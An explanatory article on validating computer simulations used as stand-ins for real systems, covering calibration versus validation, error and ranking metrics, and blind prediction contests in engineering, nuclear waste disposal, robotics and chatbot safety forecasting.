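# Validating Simulations Used as Stand-ins for Real Systems: Key Mechanisms, Added Detail and Lessons for AI Evaluation

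## What a simulation proxy is and what validating one means

A simulation is a computer model that imitates how a real system behaves over time. Engineers, scientists and regulators often use one to judge a system they cannot test directly, or could test only at great expense or risk, such as a building in a strong earthquake, an epidemic under a new policy, a robot outside the laboratory or a chatbot before its release. The real system is called the *target system*. *Proxy evaluation* means judging the target system by results from a substitute, in this case a simulation.

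A great deal depends on the simulation that stands in for Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel. In October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the company Posiva to operate the repository, Onkalo, at Olkiluoto. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), and disposal should continue until the 2120s. The iron and copper canisters will sit in bentonite clay 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock. The government could not grant the licence without a favourable opinion from Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, which gave one that August in *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026).

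STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) requires the yearly radiation dose to the most exposed people to stay below 0.1 millisievert, a few per cent of what an average person receives from natural sources, for at least several thousand years. Nobody can wait that long to check, so Posiva has to show it by calculation. Its analysts work out how much radioactive material would leave the waste, get through the barriers and reach the surface, and then what dose a family or small village would receive if it lived off the land nearby, with a small lake and a shallow well. The inputs come from laboratory experiments, geological surveys and natural analogues (places where similar processes have run for a very long time). STUK also runs or commissions its own comparative analyses. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that the review overran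 partly because STUK had found uncertainties and still had to analyse their effect on long-term safety.

### Verification, calibration and validation

*Verification* means checking that the computer solves the model's equations or rules correctly. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) divides it into two parts, as defined in SimTK's glossary entry *Verification*. Code verification looks for mistakes in the software and in how it carries out the algorithms. Calculation verification establishes how accurate a particular solution is. Neither checks whether the equations describe the real system, since a program can solve the wrong equation accurately. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argued that engineers can already verify with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

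*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until the model fits known data. *Validation* means comparing the model's predictions with observed outcomes that weren't used to build or tune it. People easily confuse the two because both can produce a graph where the model's curve matches the measured points.

A small example from groundwater shows the difference. Suppose a hydrologist wants to know how soon a pollutant leaking from a dump will reach a river. The dump stands on a strip of land between two parallel rivers at the same level, a distance *L* apart. Rain seeps into the ground at a rate *R*, and the ground passes water sideways with an ease that hydrologists call transmissivity, *T*. In the textbook solution for steady flow, the water table at distance *x* from one river stands above the rivers by

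*h* = *R* · *x* · (*L* − *x*) / (2*T*)

The height of the water depends only on the ratio of *R* to *T*. If the true seepage is 200 millimetres a year and the hydrologist chooses 100 and half the true transmissivity, the model still matches the water level in every well exactly. But the speed of the water depends on *R* itself, so the model's groundwater moves at half the true speed, and a pollutant that will arrive in 25 years takes 50 in the model.

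Ten new wells would not expose the mistake, because the model would match their water levels too. Measuring how long dye takes to travel through the ground to the river would expose it. The test data therefore have to be new and also bear on the quantity that the decision depends on.

It is hard to keep test data separate from the data used to tune a model. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a common routine in which modellers tune a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. According to the paper, the test usually goes badly and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which turns the test data into more calibration data. A *blind prediction* guards against this because the predictor fixes it before seeing the outcome, and so cannot tune towards the answer. *Blind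 Blast Simulation* (Schwer, 2015), a critique of one prediction contest, calls blind prediction an essential part of any validation effort.

### Ways of being wrong

Predictions can be wrong because of bias or scatter, which need different remedies. *Bias* is the average amount by which predictions lie above or below the outcomes. *Scatter* is how much the errors vary from case to case. If an engineer overestimates the strength of every beam by 10 per cent, the estimates have a bias but no scatter, and a colleague who knows this can correct them. If the engineer overestimates half the beams by 30 per cent and underestimates the rest by 30 per cent, the bias is zero and no single correction helps.

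A *conservative prediction* errs on the safe side, for example by putting a beam's strength below its true value or a failure rate above it. The hydrologist's 50 years erred on the unsafe side, because people downstream would have believed they had twice as long as they did. STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* requires Posiva to choose methods and inputs so that actual releases and doses will, with a high degree of certainty, be lower than the calculated ones. When analysts simplify a model, the guide forbids them to overestimate how well the barriers work, or to underestimate it too much. That seems sensible, because a good design can fail in a model built entirely from worst cases for reasons that have little to do with the real rock and clay.

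A method that underestimates strength on average can still be unsafe for individual beams, because it will overestimate the strength of some if the scatter is large.

### Mechanism and detail

*Structural fidelity* is how well a model represents the mechanisms that control the outcome of interest, above all the nonlinear ones, where effects stop being proportional to causes. *Model complexity* is the amount of detail in a model: its parameters, components, resolution and interactions. The two are separate properties, though people often treat a more detailed model as a more faithful one. (In psychometrics "structural fidelity" refers to how well the scoring of a test mirrors the structure of the trait being measured, and in training simulation often to how closely a simulator resembles the real equipment.)

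A plastic ruler makes the separation plain. Stand it on end and press down on it with a palm. At first nothing visible happens, because the ruler shortens by a few thousandths of a millimetre. Press a little harder and it suddenly bows out sideways. This is buckling, and it sets in at a threshold. For a straight ruler whose ends are free to turn, an eighteenth-century formula due to Leonhard Euler gives the load as

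*P* = π²*EI* / *L*²

*E* is the stiffness of the plastic, *L* is the ruler's length, and *I* depends on the shape of the cross-section (width times thickness cubed, divided by 12). A ruler 300 millimetres long, 30 wide and 2 thick, made of plastic with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per square millimetre, buckles under a load of about 6.6 newtons, the weight of about 670 grams.

Suppose a modeller forgets that the ruler can bend. If the plastic crushes at 60 newtons per square millimetre, the modeller will predict that the cross-section of 60 square millimetres can carry 3,600 newtons, the weight of several people, which is more than 500 times too high. The modeller can divide the ruler into thousands of small cells, measure the stiffness and strength of each, and add the engraved markings and the room temperature, but the prediction will stay close to 3,600 newtons as long as the cells can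 move only lengthwise.

| | Without the controlling mechanism (no sideways bending) | With the controlling mechanism (sideways bending) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | One strength for the whole ruler: fails at about 3,600 newtons | Euler's formula: buckles at about 6.6 newtons |
| **Detailed model** | Thousands of measured cells that move only lengthwise: fails at about 3,600 newtons | The same cells, free to move sideways: buckles at about 6.6 newtons, and also gives the bent shape and the effect of a notch |

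Added detail helps the model in the bottom right of the table, but the one in the bottom left still gives a wrong answer despite its detail. Tests below 6 newtons would not distinguish the columns, because all four models correctly predict that the ruler holds at those loads.

Which mechanism controls the outcome depends on the question. If someone pulls on the ruler instead of pressing it, sideways bending no longer matters, and the crude strength calculation is reasonable. Structural fidelity therefore depends on the outcome and the conditions, so a model can have plenty of it for one use and none for another.

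### Can anyone show that a model is right?

Oreskes and colleagues answered no, at least for natural systems. They had in mind the nuclear waste repository then proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where government agencies and their contractors were describing models as verified and validated. Oreskes and colleagues used "verified" to mean shown to be true, a much stronger claim than engineers make when they use the word for a check on the computer's arithmetic. They preferred the word "benchmarking" for comparing a program with a known exact solution.

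Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as formal logic, the rules fix everything relevant to the conclusion, so a proof can be complete. A groundwater model is open because it needs measurements of the rock, which are always incomplete. Hydrologists also usually take these measurements at a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which may be metres or kilometres across. Modellers fill the gaps with assumptions, so when a prediction fails, they know that something is wrong but often cannot tell which assumption is to blame.

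Success is hardly easier to interpret, because more than one model can produce the same output, as the two versions of the riverside aquifer did, and two faulty assumptions can cancel each other so that a wrong model looks right. Schwer found what looks like a real case of such cancellation. After a contest to predict how reinforced concrete slabs would deflect under an air blast, two participants from industry shared their input files. Both models contained errors in their descriptions of the materials, and correcting those errors made both agree less well with the experiment.

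Concluding that a model is true because it matches observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A correct model would predict the water levels seen in wells, but a model that predicts those levels isn't necessarily correct. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that observations can *confirm* a model, meaning that they make it more probable, and more so when they are many and varied. They wanted modellers to describe how well a model performs instead of calling it valid. They thought models were mainly useful for guiding further study.

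They also worried that an input error too small to show up in the historical record could grow large over a much longer period, and that the system itself may change. They cited a review of five "post-audits", studies in which hydrologists compared old model forecasts with what had happened since. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or had failed to foresee a change in it, for instance in the climate.

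Some parts of this argument are more useful than others. The point about affirming the consequent applies to every empirical claim, even those nobody doubts, so it gives no reason to trust one model less than another. Cancelling errors and changed conditions are more useful concerns, because they affect some models far more than others and people can look for them. The paper's only evidence about outcomes is the post-audits, a small sample of five groundwater studies.

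Two years later Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Much of the dispute disappears once the claim being tested is only that a model is good enough for a stated purpose over a stated range of conditions. Users need to know this because every model simplifies, and its builders know from the outset that it is false in some respects. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker distinguishes two conceptions of a model's quality, fitness for purpose and accurate, comprehensive representation. In *Model Evaluation* (2024), she points out that the choice between them affects what evaluators have to examine.

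Engineering bodies have largely taken the purpose-based view. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), part of a course on verification, validation and uncertainty, teaches engineers to compare the domain where they intend to use a model with the domain where it has been validated. Its companion, *VVUQ Intro Module Part 1 Credibility* (2025), teaches them to ask what would follow if the result were inaccurate. By this standard, the ruler model that leaves out bending is adequate for pulling and for pressing with less than 6 newtons, but not for pressing harder.

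The standard also helps with Onkalo, up to a point. Posiva has to show that the dose stays under a limit, not predict the dose in a given century, so it can be badly wrong about how far under the limit the dose will be. But the intended use covers thousands of years, longer than any experiment. The standard also leaves open who sets the purpose. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues objected that this does not settle whether the regulations are adequate.

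Outside the tested range, we can trust a model only if we have reason to think it contains whatever will control the outcome there. A modeller can try to identify the few mechanisms that matter and represent them well, or add detail in the hope that it includes the right mechanism. Adding detail can work. A detailed model of a slightly crooked ruler, with cells free to move in any direction, will buckle when its ends are pushed together, even if its builder has never heard of buckling. But each addition brings parameters that someone must measure or tune, and a model with enough free parameters can fit almost anything.

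*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the same difficulty in simulated societies where language models play the people. These agents plan, remember and converse far more like humans than earlier agents that followed simple rules, but researchers have not yet shown that they behave as real individuals and groups do. The question for bridges, epidemics and chatbots alike is whether accuracy comes from the right mechanisms or from more detail.

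## Measuring how well predictions match outcomes

To find out whether mechanism or detail makes a simulation accurate, researchers need a measure of accuracy. They have several, and these often rank the same simulations differently. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Four systems attempt the same task, and in real use they succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time. Two simulations serve as proxies for them:

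| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True success rate** | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **Proxy A** | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| **Proxy B** | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

Proxy A puts the systems in the right order but predicts every rate at a quarter of its true value. Proxy B is right on average because its errors cancel, but it swaps the two weaker systems with each other, and likewise the two stronger ones. Proxy A scores perfectly on some of the measures below, and Proxy B does on others.

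### Single quantities

Structural engineers usually divide the observed value by the predicted one:

*θ* = observed / predicted

If the quantity is a strength, a ratio above 1 means that the prediction was conservative. If it is a displacement or a failure rate, a ratio above 1 is on the unsafe side. Over many tests, the mean of the ratios, *μ*, shows the bias. The coefficient of variation shows the scatter:

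*V* = *s* / *μ*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the ratios from their mean. The engineer whose predicted beam strengths were all 10 per cent too high gets a *μ* of 0.91 and a *V* of zero. The engineer whose predictions were split between 30 per cent too high and 30 per cent too low gets a *V* of 0.30, but a *μ* of 1.10. This is because the two ratios are 0.77 and 1.43, and 1.43 is further from 1. The mean ratio therefore slightly distorts the bias when the scatter is large.

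De Putter, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of the resistance modeling uncertainty*, used these measures to compare 19 ways of setting up a computer model of a reinforced concrete beam. They used each one to simulate 101 beams that other researchers had broken in laboratories, for a total of 1,919 simulations. They paid more attention to *V* than to *μ*, because safety rules can easily correct for a known bias.

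A mean close to 1 can hide errors. One set-up had a mean of 0.998 over all the beams, but its mean was 1.070 for the 57 beams with stirrups (steel loops that resist shearing) and 0.903 for the 44 without them, so it underestimated the failure load of one kind of beam and overestimated that of the other. Another set-up had a mean of 1.023 but often predicted the wrong kind of failure. Of the 32 beams that failed in the laboratory when a diagonal crack opened, the model predicted that 24 would fail at a higher load, by crushing of the concrete. When de Putter and colleagues instead took the load at which the diagonal crack opened in the model as the failure load, *V* fell from 0.181 to 0.118.

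The ratio also leaves out how precisely anyone knows the two numbers in it. ASME's standard V&V 20, written for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, deals with this. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, explains the method, which he helped to develop and whose committee he chaired. It starts from the difference between the simulated value *S* and the measured value *D*:

*E* = *S* − *D*

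Four things contribute to *E*: the error of the model itself, errors in its inputs, numerical errors in solving the equations, and errors in the measurement. The analyst wants the first of these and can only estimate the likely size of the other three. If they are independent, their uncertainties combine as

*u*ᵥ = √(*u*ₙ² + *u*ᵢ² + *u*ₘ²)

with *n* for numerical, *i* for input and *m* for measurement. The model's own error then probably lies somewhere between *E* − *u*ᵥ and *E* + *u*ᵥ. If *E* is much larger than *u*ᵥ, nearly all of it comes from the model. If *E* is smaller than *u*ᵥ, the model's error is probably no larger than the combined effect of the other three.

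In a teaching example from ASME (2026), a model predicts that a projectile will travel 86.61 metres, which is 6.35 metres more than the measured 80.26. The numerical and input uncertainties combine to 6.52 metres and the measurement uncertainty is 2.01, so *u*ᵥ is about 6.8. The difference is smaller than *u*ᵥ, so the comparison can't show whether the model is wrong. If *u*ᵥ had been 1 metre, the same difference would have shown that the model overshoots by roughly 5 to 7 metres.

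A small *E* relative to *u*ᵥ is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, because poor measurements and imprecise inputs can make *u*ᵥ so large that almost any model will pass. The standard is also deliberately limited to the conditions of the experiment and does not estimate the model's error anywhere else.

### Distributions

Many simulations predict a spread of outcomes instead of one value. The usual way to draw a spread is the cumulative curve, which gives, for each value *x*, the share of results at or below *x*. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the mismatch by the area between the predicted curve *F* and the observed curve *S*:

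*d* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)| d*x*

When there are equally many predictions and observations, sorting both lists from smallest to largest, pairing them off and averaging the gaps gives the area. For Proxy A, the gaps are 15, 30, 45 and 60 percentage points, so the area is 37.5 points. For Proxy B, the area is zero because its four values are the true values in a different order, and sorting removes that difference.

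Ferson and colleagues give another example, a weather model that is half a year out of phase and so predicts summer temperatures in winter. Its distribution of daily temperatures over the whole year is exactly right, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual daily temperatures is close to −1. They reply that the fault lies in the model's forecasts for particular days, and that a perfect score would be appropriate for a climate model that forecast only the yearly distribution. That seems right, but it means a good area score supports only claims about the whole collection of cases.

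The area is a practical measure because it has the same units as the quantity being predicted, such as millimetres or newtons, and for one prediction and one observation it is just the difference between them. Small discrepancies in the tails of the distribution hardly change it. Ferson and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for someone worried about the one earthquake in a hundred that brings a building down.

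The absolute value removes the direction of the error, but analysts can recover it by finding, for each observation, the share of the predicted distribution at or below it. If the model is right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they all fall below 0.5, the model's predictions are consistently too high. Analysts can also use these shares to pool observations from different experiments, each with its own predicted distribution.

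*Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) objects that nobody knows how large an area should count as failure. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) objects that noisier measurements can make a model look better. If the model predicts a wide spread, the noise widens the observed spread too, which can bring the two curves closer together.

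Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, use the area to put a margin around predictions for untested conditions. In their example, a model predicts the thrust of a nozzle, and hypothetical experiments at pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals give areas between 23 and 28.8 newtons. The model is meant to be used at 6 megapascals. A straight line fitted to the areas reaches 35.6 newtons at that pressure, and the uncertainty of the line adds 9.7, so they allow for a model error of 45.3 newtons in either direction. The procedure assumes that the error keeps growing at the same rate. That assumption would fail if a new mechanism started at 4 megapascals, in the way that the ruler starts to buckle at a threshold.

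Another common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)|

It runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 if all its predictions lie below the smallest observation, no matter how far below.

### The rocking podium

An earthquake-engineering contest shows how a distribution can be useful when single predictions fail, and how much the choice of measure matters. It concerned structures that can lift off their base and rock in an earthquake. Lifting limits the forces that reach the rest of the structure. Engineers have nevertheless avoided the design, because a tiny change in a model's parameters produces a very different motion. Experimenters seldom get the same result when they repeat a test, and some have called the behaviour chaotic.

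Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Prediction Contest on the Shake Table Tests*, argued that predicting the response to one particular ground motion was too strict a test. Nobody knows which motion the next earthquake will bring, so a designer needs to know how the responses spread over all the motions a site might plausibly experience. They cited earlier work that compared 600 shake-table tests of a rocking structure with 600 simulations using a simple model George Housner published in 1963. The model failed to reproduce individual responses but reproduced their statistics well enough for design.

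For the contest they used a structure that was harder to predict, an aluminium slab on four metre-tall steel tubes that could wobble in every direction. They shook it at the University of Bristol with two sets of 100 artificial ground motions. They generated one set from a record of the 1940 El Centro earthquake in California and the other, more intense set from a record of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. The cumulative curve of the slab's largest displacements was statistically stable. A small disturbance can change the slab's response to each motion but leave the spread over all 100 much the same.

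Thirteen teams then predicted the two curves blind, knowing the dimensions of the podium and the recorded movements of the table but not the displacements. The organisers ranked them by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the predicted and observed curves, averaged over the two sets. The winners, from the University of Toronto, scored 0.27 on the El Centro set and 0.11 on the Chi-Chi set, an average of 0.19. This means their predicted share of motions staying below a given displacement was off by at most 27 percentage points on the first set and 11 on the second. A team from Berkeley came second with 0.21, and the last team scored 0.99.

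Vassiliou and colleagues concluded that the response is predictable in the statistical sense. The Chi-Chi results support this well, since five teams scored 0.16 or better, but the El Centro results support it less because no team scored better than 0.25. The ranking also depended heavily on the set of motions, with the team that came first on El Centro coming eleventh on Chi-Chi.

In *3D rocking motion* (2021), the organisers ranked the same predictions again by the error in the median displacement:

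|predicted median − observed median| / observed median

The top two teams kept their places, but the ranking below them changed considerably. Team 6 rose from sixth to third, and Team 8 fell from ninth to twelfth. This is partly because the formula limits the error to 1 for a model that predicts too little movement but sets no limit for one that predicts too much. Team 7's model predicted only about a twentieth of the real displacement, with median errors of 0.95 and 0.94, yet it moved up from last place to tenth. Team 11's model overestimated the movement and dropped from eleventh to last. Its median was nearly four times too high on El Centro, and on Chi-Chi it predicted that the podium would overturn. For a designer, Team 11's errors are much less dangerous than Team 7's, because they would lead to a structure with extra safety margin.

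In the contest, software that treats the structure as continuous material and software that treats it as separate pieces both produced good and bad predictions. How a model lost energy seems to have mattered more. Many earthquake models use Rayleigh damping, a mathematically convenient way to remove energy in proportion to a structure's mass and stiffness. The real podium lost energy mainly by sliding, which left metal shavings behind, and by passing vibrations into the table. The two best teams set Rayleigh damping to zero and modelled friction directly. A team that used about 1 per cent Rayleigh damping predicted too little movement, and Team 11, whose model had no energy loss, predicted too much. The shavings make it plausible that damping decided the result, but the contest alone can't prove it because the thirteen models differed in many other ways.

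### Rare events

For rare events the plain difference between two rates is nearly useless. If a forecast gives 1 failure in 100,000 uses and there are 10, the difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, although users meet ten times as many failures as expected. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, faced this problem when they forecast how often OpenAI's chatbots would misbehave after release. They report a symmetric multiplicative error, which for two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ is

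max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

A forecast three times the actual value and one a third of the actual value both score 3, which avoids the lopsidedness of the podium's median error. Under this score, Team 7 would have scored nearly 20 and Team 11, on El Centro, nearly 4. But the score doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, so it can't show whether a forecast is conservative.

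The ratio becomes infinite if one of the rates is zero, as happens often when events are rare and samples limited. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the raw rate *K*/*N* (*K* events in *N* trials) with

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

The smoothing adds half an event and half a non-event to the observed counts. With zero events, the smoothed rate is 0.5 per 100,000 after 100,000 trials, but 50 per 100,000 after 1,000 trials. A forecast based on a count of zero, and its multiplicative error, therefore depend mostly on how many trials were run.

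Multiplicative error is easy to understand but awkward for statistical tests, because it takes no account of how much evidence lies behind each rate. For their formal tests Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, here per trial:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

*p* is the forecast probability, and *K* and *N* come from the observed outcomes. A lower score means the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. Forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens even once.

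Common events outweigh rare ones in the score. Suppose a forecast gives 120 per 100,000 for an event whose true rate is 300, and 1 per 100,000 for an event whose true rate is 4. The second forecast is further off as a ratio, but the first adds about 37 times as much to the score. If the rare event is the dangerous one, an average over both will mostly reflect the harmless one. For a rare event, a forecast ten times too high also adds nearly five times as much to the score as a forecast ten times too low, although most people responsible for safety would prefer the high one.

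### Rankings

Often the user only wants to know which of several candidates is best. The most common measure here is the Pearson correlation between the simulated values *x* and the real values *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Proxy A scores 1 even though each of its values is a quarter of the real value. Proxy B scores 0.6.

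Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With *n* candidates, no ties, and *g* for the gap between a candidate's simulated and real rank,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*g*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

A simulation's *ρ* is 1 if it ranks the systems in the right order, even if the relation between predictions and outcomes is curved. Proxy A again gets 1. Proxy B ranks every system one place too high or too low, so Σ*g*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.6.

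Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both correlations wanting for ranking robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements. When the policies perform almost equally well, random variation in the real tests can change Pearson's *r* drastically. Spearman's *ρ* treats a swap of two nearly equal policies like a swap of a good one and a bad one. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation. For each pair of candidates *i* and *j* with real success rates *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the violation is |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if simulation and reality put them in a different order, and zero if the order agrees. Each candidate keeps its largest violation, and the measure is the average of these:

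MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(*i*, *j*)

Proxy A has a rank violation of zero, the best possible score. Proxy B ranks each system in the wrong order relative to one other system, whose true rate is 20 points away, so its rank violation is 20 points. If the true rates had been 20, 21, 60 and 61 per cent, with the same swaps, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.6, but the rank violation would be only 1 point.

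In practice, the measures can give different answers about which simulator matches reality better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot policies under changes such as blur and different lighting. The simulator SIMPLER had slightly higher Pearson (0.70 against 0.67) and Spearman (0.7 against 0.6) correlations with the real results than the simulator REALM. But its rank violation was also higher, at 10.2 points against 4.6, because the policies it ranked in the wrong order differed more in real performance.

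With so few candidates, all these numbers are unreliable. Ordering four systems at random gives a Spearman correlation of 0.6 or better about one time in five. *H2RBench* (2026) had four methods for each robot task, so it pooled 16 pairs of method and task before calculating its correlations. Pooling makes the correlation less noisy, but the result also reflects differences between tasks. If some tasks are easy in both simulation and reality and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulation can't predict which methods do better on any one task.

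A correlation also holds only for the outcome measured. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), results from simulated and physical robots correlated strongly for how often policies completed their tasks (*r* = 0.91) but barely for how often they broke safety rules (*r* = 0.09).

None of the ranking measures depends on whether the level is right, so a careful study adds one that does. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated tests of surgical robots, gives the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rate, alongside Pearson and the rank violation. For the two invented proxies, the full set looks like this:

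| Measure | Best possible | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of true/predicted | 1 | 4 | 1.15 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean bias error | 0 | −37.5 points | 0 |
| Area between cumulative curves | 0 | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Negative log-likelihood per trial | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
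| Mean maximum rank violation | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

Proxy B's log-likelihood is less impressive than it looks, since a forecast of 50 per cent for every system would score 0.69.

Proxy A is the better choice for picking the best system, because it correctly ranks System 4 first. Proxy B ranks System 3 first, but System 3's real success is 20 points lower than System 4's. Proxy A also suits a developer checking whether a change has made a system better or worse.

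Proxy B suits someone who will run all four systems equally often and wants to know the overall success rate, which it correctly predicts to be 50 per cent. It can also help to decide which systems are good enough, depending on the pass mark. If a system must succeed at least half the time, Proxy B correctly passes Systems 3 and 4, while Proxy A fails all four. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, Proxy B wrongly passes System 3 and wrongly fails System 4.

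Proxy A is easier to repair. A real test of System 2 would show 40 per cent where the proxy gave 10, and multiplying all the proxy's rates by four would then correct them. But the user would first have to test several systems to learn that the factor is the same for each. Without that correction, how much harm the error does depends on its direction. Proxy A understates success rates, which is conservative, but if the same figures were failure rates, it would give 20 per cent for a system that fails 80 per cent of the time.

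## Blind prediction trials and the spread of their results

A good score means less when the modeller already knew the answer. In *Uncertainty in the Simulation of Concrete Fracture and Comparison with Blind Competitions*, Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report both blind and non-blind results for ATENA, a program from the Cervenkas' own company that simulates how concrete cracks and breaks. In an earlier comparison with 33 reinforced concrete members of known strength, the ratio of observed to predicted strength had a mean of 0.98 and a coefficient of variation of 0.08. The team also made blind predictions for eight tests across five contests, with errors ranging from 25 per cent too low to 69 per cent too high. Converted to the same ratio, the blind results also have a mean of 0.98, but their coefficient of variation is about 0.26.

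The bias was the same, but the scatter was three times as large. There were only eight tests, and some of the contests involved unusual structures, which may explain part of the difference. But Cervenka and colleagues also warn that an analyst who knows the result may adjust the settings until the model fits.

### How a trial works

A blind trial usually has five steps:

1. The organisers give every entrant the same description of the structure, its materials and the load.
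2. Each entrant builds a model and submits a prediction that nobody may change afterwards.
3. A laboratory carries out the physical test.
4. The organisers disclose the measurements.
5. They compare the measurements with all the predictions, preferably under scoring rules announced at the start.

The test can also come before the submissions, as long as the entrants don't see the measurements. ASTM E1355, an American standard for fire models, distinguishes blind simulations from open and specified ones. In an open simulation the modeller also has the experimental results, and in a specified one the modeller receives a finished input file and only has to run it. According to *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009), most validations of fire models are open. A specified simulation mainly tests the program, while a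 blind one is closer to how engineers work because it tests the program together with its input data and the modeller's judgement.

A trial teaches much more when it includes many tests. If a laboratory breaks only one beam, nobody can tell how much of a prediction's error comes from the model and how much from the peculiarities of that beam. Schwer recommends repeating a test three times and estimating the measurement error. The rocking podium contest went much further and used 200 ground motions. *Blind-prediction of the dynamic behavior of 3D-printed masonry-like structures* (Ghezelbash, Aşıkoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent contest in which the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center shook 29 identical small 3D-printed structures that imitated masonry, each with a different earthquake record. Entrants had to predict how likely the structures were to collapse and how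 far their walls would bend outwards, so one lucky guess would not have been enough to do well.

The organisers should also measure the inputs that the models need. In concrete contests they often supply only the compressive strength, although an accurate simulation also needs at least the tensile strength and the energy it takes to open a crack. Entrants then have to guess the missing values, so the comparison partly tests their guesses. Measuring several of the predicted quantities also helps, because a faulty model can easily get one right by accident. Unless the entrants publish their models, nobody can find out why one prediction was better than another.

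### The Dalmarnock fire

In July 2006 researchers set fire to a furnished living room in a 23-storey building in Glasgow by lighting a wastepaper basket filled with newspaper and heptane, a liquid fuel. The fire spread to a blanket, the sofa and then a bookcase. Five minutes after ignition the room reached *flashover*, when nearly everything that can burn in a room ignites almost at once. More than 270 sensors recorded the temperatures.

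Seven teams submitted ten simulations. They received the dimensions of the flat, the position and material of each piece of furniture, 50 photographs, weather data and a laboratory measurement of the heat given off by a replica of the sofa. They were also told that the experimenters broke a window 800 seconds after ignition. Rein and colleagues point out that fire engineers normally have far less information. The organisers also passed on news reports and a short video showing the room before and after the fire, but withheld the measurements taken during it. They asked for the most accurate forecast possible, without safety margins, so the results don't show how safe a building designed with these programs would be.

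| Simulation | Program | Where the early heat of the fire came from | Flashover (seconds) | Highest average smoke temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | CFAST | Test of a different sofa | 850 | 790 |
| A2 | FDS4 | Test of a different sofa | 290 | 500 |
| B | FDS4 | Replica sofa, extended | 840 | 690 |
| C | CFAST | Replica sofa, as measured | none | 200 |
| D1 | FDS4 | User's assumed curve | 200 | 720 |
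| D2 | FDS4 | Calculated by the program | 80 | 1,150 |
| E1 | FDS4 | Calculated, apart from the burning basket | 180 | 900 |
| E2 | FDS4 | User's assumed curve | 180 | 610 |
| F1 | FDS4 | Replica sofa, extended | 720 | 590 |
| F2 | FDS4 | Replica sofa, extended | 850 | 720 |
| **Measured** | | | **300** | **750** |

The predicted flashover times ranged from 73 per cent too early to 183 per cent too late, and one simulation predicted no flashover. The predicted highest temperatures ranged from 73 per cent too low to 53 per cent too high. Simulation A2 missed the flashover time by only ten seconds, but its predicted smoke temperature was 250 degrees too low. Rein and colleagues still wrote that no simulation had predicted the flashover time accurately. They judged one of the ten simulations good, four acceptable in some sense and five poor.

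Chance variation in the fire can't explain errors of this size. The researchers burned an identical room two floors below, with much more ventilation and less heptane, and its time to flashover was within ten seconds of the first room's.

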